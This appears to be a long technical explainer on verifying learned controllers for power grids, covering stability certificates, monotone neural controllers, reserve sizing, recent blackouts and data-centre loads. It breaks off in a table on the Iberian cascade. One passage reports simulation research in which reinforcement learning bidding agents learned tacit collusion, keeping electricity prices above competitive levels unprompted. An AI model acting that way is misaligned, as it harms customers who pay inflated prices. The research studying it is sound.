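A generator that sends 0.8 pu of power to a large 50 Hz grid over lines that can carry at most 1.6 pu settles 30° ahead of the grid, because the flow is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. The lines would also carry 0.8 pu at 150°, but beyond that angle they carry less than the turbine supplies, so the rotor speeds up and falls out of step. During a nearby short circuit, the lines may carry almost nothing while the turbine keeps driving the rotor. If the rotor stores enough energy to supply 1 pu for four seconds and nothing damps its motion, breakers have about 0.23 seconds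 to clear the fault. After that the generator cannot recover, although a power flow program would still find an acceptable state at 30°.

Neural networks can screen for some kinds of instability. Stiasny and colleagues trained them to predict how well a proposed North Sea wind hub would damp small disturbances after any single outage. A learned controller is harder to check than a screening tool, because a proof of stability has to cover how the grid and the controller affect each other.

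### The swing equation and a drop in frequency

The swing equation describes how a generator's speed responds to a power imbalance. For bus *i*, with voltage angle θ and frequency deviation ω,

$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i,\qquad M_i\,\dot\omega_i=p_i-D_i\,\omega_i-u_i(\omega_i)-\sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

*M* is inertia, and *p* is the power generated at the bus minus local demand. *D* measures how much generators and loads respond to frequency without the controller. The controller reduces the power injected at the bus by *u*, which is negative when frequency is low. The last term is the power flowing out along the lines, where *B* is each line's maximum flow.

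Added up over a whole grid, the line flows cancel. Suppose that a hypothetical 50 Hz grid stores 150 GVA·s of rotational energy and loses 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of generation. Demand falls by 0.3 GW for each hertz that frequency drops, and batteries supply 2.7 GW per hertz. If *x* is the drop in hertz,

$$6\,\dot x=1.2-0.3\,x-2.7\,x$$

The 6 is 2 × 150/50. Frequency starts to fall at 0.2 Hz per second, is down by 0.25 Hz after two seconds, and settles at 49.6 Hz. Without the batteries, it would take about seven seconds to fall past 48.8 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in Britain. Halving the inertia would double the initial rate of fall but leave the final frequency the same. Governors on conventional plants take seconds to act, so real frequency usually dips below its final value before settling.

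### Three kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function works like a measure of stored energy that always decreases. Write the grid and its controller together as *ẋ* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is now the full state and *x*\* the state in which it should settle. The function *V* must satisfy

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ and }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0\ \text{ for every other } x \text{ in a region } R$$

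The second inequality means that *V* falls along every path. If all the states with *V* below some value form a bounded set inside *R*, the grid returns to *x*\* from any of them, so the set is part of the region of attraction.

Returning eventually is not enough if frequency passes 48.8 Hz on the way. A barrier certificate deals with that by separating the starting states, *I*, from the unsafe ones, *U*:

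$$B(x)\le 0 \text{ on } I,\qquad B(x)>0 \text{ on } U,\qquad \nabla B(x)\cdot f(x)<0 \text{ wherever } B(x)=0$$

In the example, *B* = *x* − 0.45 is a barrier. At a drop of 0.45 Hz, demand and batteries together respond with 1.35 GW, more than the 1.2 GW lost, so frequency is rising and cannot fall below 49.55 Hz. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) applies barrier functions to an agent that disconnects customers in a voltage emergency, and tests it in simulation on a 39-bus grid.

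Reachability analysis needs no such function. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after each time step:

$$\hat X_0\supseteq I,\qquad \hat X_{t+1}\supseteq F(\hat X_t),\qquad \hat X_t\cap U=\varnothing\ \text{ for } t=0,\dots,T$$

*F* is the change over one step. If the loss in the example lies between 1.0 and 1.2 GW, two half-second steps give a frequency drop of 0.146 to 0.175 Hz. The exact equation gives 0.131 to 0.157 Hz, which lies partly outside the computed range. A proof about a model that moves in steps therefore holds for the real, continuous system only if it accounts for the stepping error. The proof also covers only *T* steps.

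### Monotone controllers for frequency

Finding a Lyapunov function for an arbitrary neural network is difficult. It is easier to choose the function first, work out which controllers make it decrease, and train only those. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) does this for the inverters of solar plants, batteries and electric vehicles.

Their condition is simple. Each controller must be monotone, which here means that *u* never decreases as frequency rises, and for this service it must also do nothing at zero deviation. A single bus shows why this works. Let ω\* be the settled deviation and *V* = ½*M*(ω − ω\*)². Then

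$$\dot V=-D(\omega-\omega^*)^2-(\omega-\omega^*)\big(u(\omega)-u(\omega^*)\big)$$

If the controller is monotone, the two brackets in the last term never have opposite signs, so *V* falls until the frequency settles. For a whole grid, Cui and colleagues add to *V* a small correction term and the energy held in the angle differences between buses.

They build the condition into the network. For positive deviations its output is

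$$u(\omega)=\sum_{j=1}^m q_j\,\max(0,\ \omega-b_j),\qquad 0=b_1\le b_2\le\dots\le b_m,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{l}q_j\ge 0\ \text{ for every } l$$

This function is piecewise linear. It bends at each *b*, and each partial sum of the *q*s is the slope of one segment. No slope is negative, so the controller is monotone whatever values training produces. A mirrored copy of the function handles negative deviations, and two more ReLUs keep the output within the inverter's limits.

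The theorem assumes lines without losses, voltages fixed at 1 pu and angle differences below 90° between connected buses. Its energy argument is sound only for states with too little energy to leave this region of angles. Cui and colleagues overstate the result by saying that the grid settles from any state in the region, whatever its frequencies. In the opening example, breakers that clear the fault after 0.25 seconds leave the rotor at 86°, inside the region. With light damping and no controller response (which still counts as monotone), the rotor is then moving fast enough to pass 150° and fall out of step.

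The experiments used a 39-bus model of the New England grid with 10 generators. An unconstrained neural network reached a stable training score, but when Cui and colleagues ran it as a controller, the grid broke into large oscillations. Training had used a limited number of two-second runs, which did not reveal the problem. The monotone network kept the grid stable. With random starting frequencies up to 0.15 Hz from equilibrium, it had an average score about 11% lower than the best linear controller on a combined measure of frequency deviation and control effort, where lower is better. When demand at one bus rose by 0.05 pu, frequency fell by a similar amount under both controllers, but the learned one used much less power. These disturbances are small, so the tests provide little evidence about the large ones for which a proof would be most useful.

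Such a controller, like a governor, does not return frequency to its nominal value. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) puts monotone networks inside a controller that adds up past frequency deviations, and proves that it settles at the cheapest steady state.

### Monotone controllers for voltage

Voltage controllers can become unstable by overcorrecting. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, study inverters that adjust reactive power, *q*, in steps:

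$$q(t+1)=q(t)+\epsilon\,\big(\phi(v(t))-q(t)\big),\qquad v=Xq+\hat v$$

The neural networks φ turn measured voltages into target levels of reactive power, and ε is the fraction of the way that each inverter moves per step. *X* describes how reactive power changes voltage, and *v̂* is the voltage without it. The theorem requires φ to lower reactive power as voltage rises, and

$$\epsilon<\min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1+L^2\,\|X\|^2}\right\}$$

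where *L* is the steepest slope of φ. Suppose there is one bus, with *X* = 0.5 and *L* = 4. A controller that jumps straight to its target (ε = 1) turns each voltage error into one twice as large in the opposite direction, so the voltage swings ever more widely. The theorem guarantees stability for ε below 0.4. In this simple case anything below 0.67 would work, so the condition is cautious.

Earlier methods required every inverter's controller to be monotone in its own voltage. Yuan and colleagues require it only of the network as a whole:

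$$\sum_i\big(\phi_i(v)-\phi_i(v')\big)(v_i-v_i')\le 0\quad\text{for all } v,\,v'$$

This lets inverters use measurements from other buses over whatever communication links exist. The controllers are built from input convex neural networks, whose output is a convex function of the input and therefore has a monotone gradient. Yuan and colleagues trained the controllers to imitate OPF solutions and simulated them on the University of California, San Diego microgrid using campus data. Communication improved performance in these simulations.

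Another approach limits the slope of each controller. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), controllers with individually optimised slope limits had costs about 18% lower on average than a linear controller, and about 5% lower than learned controllers that shared one limit. Training without any stability constraint could again produce unstable controllers.

### Where the theorems stop

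| Departure from the model | Frequency theorem | Voltage theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Not covered | Not covered beyond the fixed steps |
| Saturation (an inverter at its limit) | Covered, but frequency may settle too low | Covered, but voltage may settle outside its limits |
| Line losses | Assumed to be zero | Ignored; the full equations give only a local guarantee |
| Inverter dynamics | Inverters respond at once and never trip | The same |
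| Change of topology | Covered if a suitable settled state exists and the grid starts close enough to it | Proof needs a new check, because *X* changes |

Delay is the most serious omission for frequency control. Suppose the batteries respond to the frequency of τ seconds ago. With *K* for their response in GW per hertz and *M* for the grid's inertia (the 6 in the example), and ignoring the response of demand, the frequency settles only if

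$$\tau<\frac{\pi M}{2K}$$

With *M* = 6 and *K* = 2.7, the batteries can respond about 3.5 seconds late before the grid becomes unstable. If the grid has half the inertia and the batteries respond four times as strongly, the limit is 0.44 seconds. Both controllers are monotone, so both meet the theorem's condition for stability. Cui and colleagues simulated detailed generator models and the phase-locked loops that inverters use to measure frequency, and the learned controller remained stable. But the proof does not cover those models or the kind of inverter trip that caused the Odessa losses.

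A provably stable controller can also let frequency fall too far when the batteries saturate. If the batteries in the example can supply only 0.6 GW, demand has to fall by the other 0.6 GW, which takes a 2 Hz drop in frequency. Without load shedding, frequency would settle at 48 Hz. On a British grid, automatic relays would have started disconnecting customers at 48.8 Hz.

A switching action can invalidate the voltage proof without making the voltage unstable. If rerouting doubles *X* in the one-bus example, the theorem's limit on ε falls from 0.4 to 0.12. The theorem then no longer guarantees stability for a controller with ε = 0.3, although the voltage would still settle. The operator could choose ε in advance for the worst topology, but the controller would then correct the voltage more slowly.

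The frequency theorem requires lossless lines because its energy accounting assumes that all the power entering one end of a line leaves at the other. For lossy lines, no general formula for a suitable energy function exists.

### How large a system can be verified?

A neural network can learn a Lyapunov function when no formula is available, but someone must then prove that the learned function satisfies the Lyapunov conditions everywhere. The usual tool is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which either proves a formula for every value in a range or finds a counterexample. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses an SMT solver for systems with random noise, because the trained function may contain approximation errors.

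In *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) tried this on electric railways whose substations use inverters to supply one continuous overhead line. The line has losses, and a short circuit can push the substations out of step. With four or five substations, SMT verification took hours or failed to finish, even for a single operating condition.

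Their alternative checks a grid of points and leaves a margin for the space between them. If no state is further than *h* from a checked point, the test at each point *x* is

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<-L_V\,(1+L_f)\,h$$

where *L*_V and *L*_f limit how fast *V* and the system's dynamics can change. Training was up to 12 times faster than with an SMT solver, and the method handled five substations. The region of attraction it found was up to 33.5 times as large as that from an older optimisation method.

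Liu and colleagues call the result a certificate, but they estimate both limits instead of proving them. *L*_f comes from the dynamics at the settled state alone, and *L*_V is the steepest slope found at the checked points. The true limits could be higher, so the test is strong evidence but not a proof. The model also leaves out voltage dynamics, so each substation contributes only one variable, its angle. With 20 points per angle, five substations need 3.2 million points and ten would need about 10 trillion.

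Reachability tools have a similar problem with size. *Branch-and-Bound for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the CROWN family of bounds to neural feedback loops, in which a neural network controls a system and receives its state as input. Its program, CLIPPER, lays out all the time steps as one long calculation and encloses the nonlinear physics between straight-line bounds, so it can handle the physics and the neural network together. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron's range or the set of possible states at an intermediate step.

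They tested CLIPPER on 12 standard problems, including cruise control, an aeroplane and a quadrotor. Four of the specifications were false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, taking between half a second and about 14 minutes, and no competing tool solved a problem that CLIPPER could not. The largest systems it proved a specification for had six state variables. It failed on the quadrotor, which has 12, and on a spacecraft with only four, so size is not the only difficulty. All the models used discrete time steps, and none represented a power grid.

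The 39-bus grid has 10 generators, each with an angle and a speed, which makes 20 state variables in the swing equation. The model in Cui and colleagues' simulations has six state variables per generator, or 60 in total, before counting governors and inverters. No general-purpose method described here has verified a learned controller on a grid model of that size. The monotone theorems apply to grids of any size, but only because they simplify the physics enough for a person to do the proof by hand.

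### Frequency response from data centres

Data centres could become a large new source of frequency response. In *Grid-Intelligent AI Data Centres for Primary Response* (2026), Zhou and Morstyn use reinforcement learning to adjust power limits across a data centre's graphics processors (GPUs) in real time, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a summary by their research group, PSAL Oxford. When frequency falls, the processors slow down and draw less power.

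*Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, by Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield, explains why power limits suit this service better than pausing jobs. Saving and reloading a large language model during training can take more than a minute, while a power limit can usually change in less than a second. Manufacturers generally don't allow limits below about 50% of rated power. In one set of tests cited in the paper, limiting a GPU to 70% of its rated power slowed jobs by 3 to 15%, depending on the job.

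Zhou's *Multiscale Power-Grid Intelligence for AI Data Centres* shows a demonstration in which a single GPU followed a rapidly changing power target with updates every half second, and 50 GPUs together followed it more smoothly. *GridFlexDC*, an Oxford University Innovation page offering the technology for licensing, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre could provide 500 MW of response with a computing delay of 0.08%. The delay is so small partly because grids seldom call on the service. The 500 MW figure matches the 50% floor, so it presumably assumes that nearly all of the site's power goes to GPUs running at full load.

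*Evaluating and Comparing the Potentials in Primary Response*, an earlier study by Zhou, Paredes and colleagues, did not use reinforcement learning. It used job records from one cluster in a data centre with 6,416 GPUs in total, and found a median potential response of about 60% of peak power for a single call. Its 15-minute steps were too coarse to show whether the response would arrive in time. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* describes a live British trial that cut the demand of 96 GPUs by more than a third in under a minute. That is useful for relieving an overloaded line but may be too slow to stop a fall in frequency, since the example grid without batteries reached load shedding in seven seconds.

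A controller that follows its target accurately can still be unstable, because on a real grid its response changes the frequency that sets the next target. The half-second updates alone add an average delay of a quarter of a second, more than half the delay that the grid in the low-inertia example could tolerate. PSAL Oxford acknowledges that multi-agent reinforcement learning lacks safety guarantees and says this keeps grid operators from adopting it. Its project aims to add the independent checks that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is developing.

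Stability would be easier to prove if the learned agent had a smaller job. A fixed monotone curve could set the data centre's total response to frequency, and the agent would decide only which GPUs slow down. The proof would then need guaranteed limits on the delay and error in that total response, but not an analysis of the agent's choices.

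## Where do weather, demand and markets depart from the model?

A grid can run short of power because a wind forecast was 100 MW too high, or because a cold spell froze the gas wells that supply its power stations. Operators can prepare for the forecast error with statistics, since wind output is a variable in their dispatch model and they have years of past errors. But the dispatch models described so far have no variable for gas pipeline pressure, so neither a reserve calculated from such a model nor a proof that a neural network respects the model's limits accounts for a loss of gas.

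### How much reserve does a forecast error require?

Let ξ be the forecast error, and let *g*(*p*, ξ) ≤ 0 stand for all the limits on a dispatch *p*. A chance-constrained dispatch may break the limits with a small probability ε:

$$\Pr\big(g(p,\xi)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

A robust dispatch must respect them for every error in a chosen set *U*, however unlikely:

$$g(p,\xi)\le 0\quad\text{for every }\xi\in U$$

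A distributionally robust dispatch is for operators who do not fully trust their statistics. It must meet the chance constraint for every probability distribution in a set 𝒫:

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim P}\big(g(p,\xi)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P$$

Suppose the shortfall in wind power, compared with the forecast, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 100 MW. The operator wants enough reserve to cover it at least 95% of the time. The amount needed depends heavily on what else the operator assumes about the shortfall.

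| Form of dispatch | Assumption about the shortfall | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained | Normal distribution | 164 MW |
| Distributionally robust | Normal, but the mean may be off by 20 MW and the standard deviation by 20% | 217 MW |
| Distributionally robust | Any distribution with a single peak | 281 MW |
| Robust | Never more than 300 MW | 300 MW |
| Distributionally robust | Any distribution at all with this mean and standard deviation | 436 MW |

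The last figure comes from a standard inequality, *R* = σ√((1 − ε)/ε), where σ is the standard deviation. It is so high because it must cover every distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW, including one with a shortfall of 436 MW one time in 20 and a surplus of 23 MW the rest of the time. The robust reserve is smaller only because the operator assumes the error never exceeds 300 MW. If the error is normally distributed, it exceeds 300 MW for about 12 hours a year.

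The second row follows Lubin, Dvorkin and Backhaus (2015), *A Robust Approach to Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Renewable Generation*. They objected that chance-constrained methods usually treat the distribution as exactly known, so they let its parameters vary within a set. Researchers have also used robust methods to choose which plants to run a day ahead. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements in Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2026) credits Bertsimas and colleagues with a robust form of security-constrained unit commitment in 2013.

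A real dispatch must satisfy many limits, and a small risk of violating each can add up to a large one. If 20 limits each have an independent 5% chance of being violated, the chance that at least one is violated is 64%. A joint chance constraint caps the probability of any violation. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) combines this constraint with a set of distributions close to a reference distribution, as measured by relative entropy.

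Chance constraints also work alongside the N-1 rule. In *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2015) compared several versions by cost and by how often violations occurred. They found that with many sources of uncertainty, line flows can be close to normally distributed even when the power injections are not. That would justify the cheaper reserve in the first row. But sums of errors are usually close to normal when the errors are only weakly related, and a storm front can push the output of every wind farm in a region the same way at once.

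### Conformal prediction and comparable data

Conformal prediction sets a reserve from past errors without assuming any shape for their distribution. The operator lists the worst shortfall on each of *n* past days, sorts the list from smallest to largest, and takes as the reserve the shortfall in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where α is the acceptable chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past days and α = 5%, *k* is 95. If tomorrow is comparable with those days, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 days. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the reserve. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's test for lists of constraints relies on similar reasoning.

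"Comparable" here means that the days are exchangeable, that is, every ordering of the same errors is equally probable. If the operator has doubled the number of wind farms since collecting the data, tomorrow's error is likely to rank near the top of the list and the argument fails. In the example above, a reserve of 164 MW leaves a 5% chance of a shortfall, but the chance rises to about 21% if the standard deviation has since grown to 200 MW. Statisticians call this kind of change distribution shift.

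Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all days. A method that fails on every stormy day can still achieve 95% coverage if one day in 20 is stormy, and those may be the days when the reserve matters most.

Recent research fits the method more closely to dispatch. *End-to-End Learning of Correlated Operating Reserve Requirements* trains a model to shape the set of errors to suit the dispatch problem, then uses conformal calibration to choose the set's size. A set can be larger than the grid needs, since many errors outside it would break no limit. *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations* (2026) therefore adjusts the size until the dispatch meets its limits as often as required. In tests on short-term reserves, this cost less than sizing the set to contain a given share of errors. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive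 Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound power outages both in each region and in total, which helps when regions fail together.

One response to distribution shift is to keep recalibrating. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes up this problem for reserves, and cites a method called adaptive conformal inference. That method changes the working value of α after each day *t*:

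$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-e_t)$$

Here *e* is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the reserve and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers the working value from 5% to 4.05%, so the next reserve is larger. Over a long period the share of misses approaches 5% even if the distribution keeps changing. But the correction comes after the miss, which may be good enough for a gradual change, such as the growth of rooftop solar, but is too late for the first night of a severe freeze.

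### Power stations that fail in the same cold spell

In February 2021 a long spell of extreme cold in Texas and the central United States raised demand and cut supply at the same time. *Preliminary Analysis of Texas 2021 Power Outages* (Mann, Biegel and colleagues, 2021) attributes the rise in demand to home heating, since over 60% of Texas homes used electric heat pumps, and the supply problems to frozen equipment and supply lines.

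Outages in the area run by the Texas operator, ERCOT, averaged 34,000 MW for more than two days, nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand of 69,871 MW, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of rolling blackouts to prevent a collapse. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Across the whole affected region, operators disconnected 23,418 MW of demand, the most in US history.

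Gas supply connected many of these failures. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) counted 1,045 generating units that broke down, ran at reduced output or failed to start, and 604 of them burned gas. US gas production fell by 28% in under two weeks, from 90.8 to 65.4 billion cubic feet a day. Utility Dive reported that getting fuel was the main problem for many gas-fired plants. A contingency list that treats each plant as a separate component does not show that dozens may depend on the same gas fields.

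Winter Storm Elliott caused even larger losses across the eastern half of the country in December 2022. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable. NAES's *FERC, NERC Release Final Report on Lessons from Winter Storm Elliott* counts 1,702 affected units, of which 47% burned gas, 21% were wind and 12% burned coal. Gas production in the 48 contiguous states fell 16% in three days, and 22% to 54% in the Marcellus and Utica shale regions, according to S&P Global. Pipeline pressure also fell, and several grid operators had to disconnect customers. FERC's chairman, Willie Phillips, complained of a "reliability gap" because no federal agency is responsible for the reliability of the gas system.

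A model of independent failures describes such events badly. Suppose a fleet has 300 units of 300 MW each, and each unit has a 10% chance of being out of service, independently of the others. On average 9,000 MW is out, with a standard deviation of about 1,560 MW. The chance of losing 34,000 MW or more is below one in 10³⁵, so under this model the Texas outages would be practically impossible.

Now suppose that one winter week in 100 brings a severe freeze, during which each unit has a 40% chance of being out. Each unit's average outage rate rises only from 10% to 10.3%, but the chance of losing at least 34,000 MW in a given winter week rises to about 0.8%, or once in 130 weeks. An engineer could hardly tell the two models apart from records of individual breakdowns, and would have to look at which units failed together and in what weather.

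Adding temperature to the model improves it, but the modeller then needs to know how cold each plant can get before it fails, and the plants' own documents were a poor guide. In the 2021 event, 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design temperature, according to the official report as quoted in FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. For Elliott, FERC gave a similar figure of nearly 80% for units that failed above their documented minimum. A verifier that assumed these temperatures were correct could have proved that most of the plants would keep running. This is the same kind of equipment model error as at Odessa, but across hundreds of plants at once.

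Statistics can't fill the gap either, because there have been so few storms of this kind. FERC put unplanned outages in earlier cold-weather events at 29,700 MW in 2011, 19,500 MW in 2014, 15,800 MW in 2018 and a preliminary 61,800 MW in 2021. With four past events, conformal prediction can guarantee with at most 80% probability that the next will be no worse than the largest so far, and Elliott was worse. The guarantee also assumes that the events are exchangeable, which is doubtful because the five struck different regions and different mixes of plant.

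A planner can still use such events as scenarios. If a freeze that disables 40% of gas-fired plants is on the contingency list, a dispatch program can at least calculate how much demand the grid could serve, and a proof can cover the result. Whether an operator could afford to hold enough reserve for such a freeze depends mostly on how the grid is built.

### Data centres that disconnect together

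Grid security rules deal mainly with the loss of generation. But on 10 July 2024 the Eastern Interconnection, which serves most of eastern North America, suddenly lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres in northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the event in detail.

A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Breakers opened and then, as designed, automatically reclosed to test whether the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so the reclosing attempts from the two ends of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. The breakers cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but local voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit during the faults.

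Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when voltage dips. After a single brief dip, the battery systems normally return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites also count the dips, and typically three within a minute make the site switch to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. In one incident, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 MW of load then dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

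Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 1.07 pu, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power. No serious harm followed, but the operators had not anticipated the loss. The line's reclosing scheme and the data centres' counters were each reasonable alone, but their interaction caused the trouble. The usual load formula could not have predicted the loss because it uses only the present voltage, while these sites responded to the number of earlier dips. A model would need a variable for each site's count, plus the private settings that determine what happens next.

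NERC (2026) later reviewed similar load drops at cryptocurrency mines. In Virginia, about 1,500 MW disconnected again in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW disconnected on 22 July 2026, the largest such loss ever for PJM, the region's grid operator. In the July event, a mechanical failure had disabled another 230-kilovolt line, and the protection again worked correctly. An initial 2,970 MW switched to backup generation, which raised the voltage and caused a further 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two waves add up to slightly more than the net fall in demand. PJM brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow 30.

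The Eastern Interconnection could absorb this because it is so large. PJM's demand alone was almost 100,000 MW that morning. On the hypothetical grid of the previous section, with 150 GVA·s of stored energy, losing 3,800 MW of demand would initially make frequency rise at about 0.63 Hz per second.

The main difficulty for a verifier is bounding the size of the contingency. A power station can lose at most its own output, which an engineer can read off its nameplate. The maximum load that data centres can drop together depends on how many of them share a sensitive setting and how many are exposed to the same voltage dip. Both numbers grow as companies build more sites, and a software update can change the first overnight. A proof that was sound for a loss of 1,500 MW in 2024 would not have covered the larger loss in July 2026.

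After issuing a first alert, NERC found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. On 4 May 2026 it issued a stronger one, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". Planners should identify faults that could make data centres drop enough load to violate planning criteria, and add them to their contingency files. They should also collect protection settings and repeat their studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Companies had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the urgency to the speed of the load drops and power oscillations it had observed, which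 took seconds and left operators little or no time to respond.

Binding rules are being developed. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file a first set. NERC (2026) sought comment on three new draft standards covering studies and modelling data, operational communications, and protection and disturbance recording. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November.

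This first phase should give modellers better data, but it does not set the voltage and frequency disturbances that a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. PJM expects NERC's standards on that in 2027. In the meantime, PJM (2026) proposes limits on when large computing loads may disconnect and requirements for how they resume drawing power after a fault. Such rules would help a verifier more than better data would, because they would replace an unknown private setting with a bound that the proof can use.

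### Bidders who respond to the dispatch rule

Market participants, unlike storms, react to the way an operator chooses a dispatch. In a wholesale market, power station owners offer quantities at prices, and the operator's software uses those prices as the costs in its optimisation. Owners see the results every day and adjust their offers, so some of the software's inputs depend on its earlier results.

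In the first three-bus grid, the operator cannot meet C's demand of 90 MW without at least 30 MW from the generator at B, which costs $60 per megawatt-hour to run. If B's owner realizes this, it can offer the power at $500. The dispatch stays the same, but the hourly cost the software calculates rises from $3,600 to $16,800. The new offer is also far outside the training data of a neural network trained on offers near $60. Klamkin and colleagues' cost certificate would still be valid, since it compares dispatches using the offers, but the dispatch it certified as cheapest would cost customers far too much.

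A published forecast can change demand as well as prices. Suppose 500 battery owners, each with a 2 MW battery, use the same trading program, which charges when the operator's published price forecast is lowest. The batteries all start charging at the same moment, adding 1,000 MW of demand that does not appear in any earlier data. The forecast may have been accurate until the batteries responded to it.

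In general, let *D*(π) be the distribution of inputs when the operator uses dispatch rule π. Historical data come from *D*(π_old), the distribution under the old rule. A test of a new rule on those data estimates

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim D(\pi_{\text{old}})}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}\text{ breaks a limit}\big)$$

while the operator needs the same probability under *D*(π_new). No quantity of historical data closes this gap. It also undermines conformal prediction, because the days before and after the change of rule are no longer exchangeable.

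Learning algorithms may widen the gap, since they can find profitable strategies that nobody programmed. In a simple example, two generators compete to supply 100 MW. Each could supply all of it at a cost of $40 per megawatt-hour, and each can offer its power at $70 or $80. If both offer at $80, they share the sales and earn $2,000 an hour each. If one drops to $70, it takes all the sales and earns $3,000, but once its rival matches the price, both earn only $1,500. Undercutting therefore gains $1,000 in the first hour and loses $500 in every later one. An agent that gives enough weight to future rewards can discover this by trial and error and keep its price high without communicating with its rival, which economists call tacit collusion.

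Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether bidding agents could learn to collude in power auctions. They simulated the market as a repeated game in which reinforcement learning agents placed bids and saw public results that only imperfectly revealed what their rivals had done. In some cases the agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level and showed signs of tacit collusion, although nobody had instructed them to collude. Electricity markets are vulnerable to this because the same few companies often bid against each other repeatedly.

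The evidence comes from simulations in which the result appeared only in some cases, so it does not show how often real trading programs raise prices. Real markets also have more participants, changing demand and regulators who watch for manipulation. Prices may rise even without independent learning if companies all buy the same software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies this possibility in electricity markets.

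A statistical guarantee of grid security depends on a prediction of how bidders will behave under the new rule. A worst-case proof avoids this by covering every offer between the market's price floor and price cap, so a high bid can make a dispatch expensive but not unsafe. Withheld capacity is more dangerous. If B's owner declares the plant unavailable, perhaps to raise the price paid to its other plants, the generator at A can deliver at most 75 MW to C before the direct line overloads. Whatever software the operator used, it would then have to disconnect 15 MW of customers.

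## What do recent blackouts show about N-1 security?

The blackout that cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began on a grid that had passed its N-1 checks. Voltage rose without a short circuit or a broken line, solar and wind plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The blackouts in Britain in 2019 and Chile in 2025 also involved losses beyond the single outages that the N-1 rule covers, though for different reasons.

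### The Iberian cascade

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the panel's findings.

Power and voltage began to swing back and forth half an hour before the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a frequency of 0.63 Hz and came from power electronics in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slower swing of 0.2 Hz between distant parts of the European grid, a pattern engineers know well.

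Operators damped both oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports. This also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it consumes. The oscillations had caused voltage dips, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest by hand.

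| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
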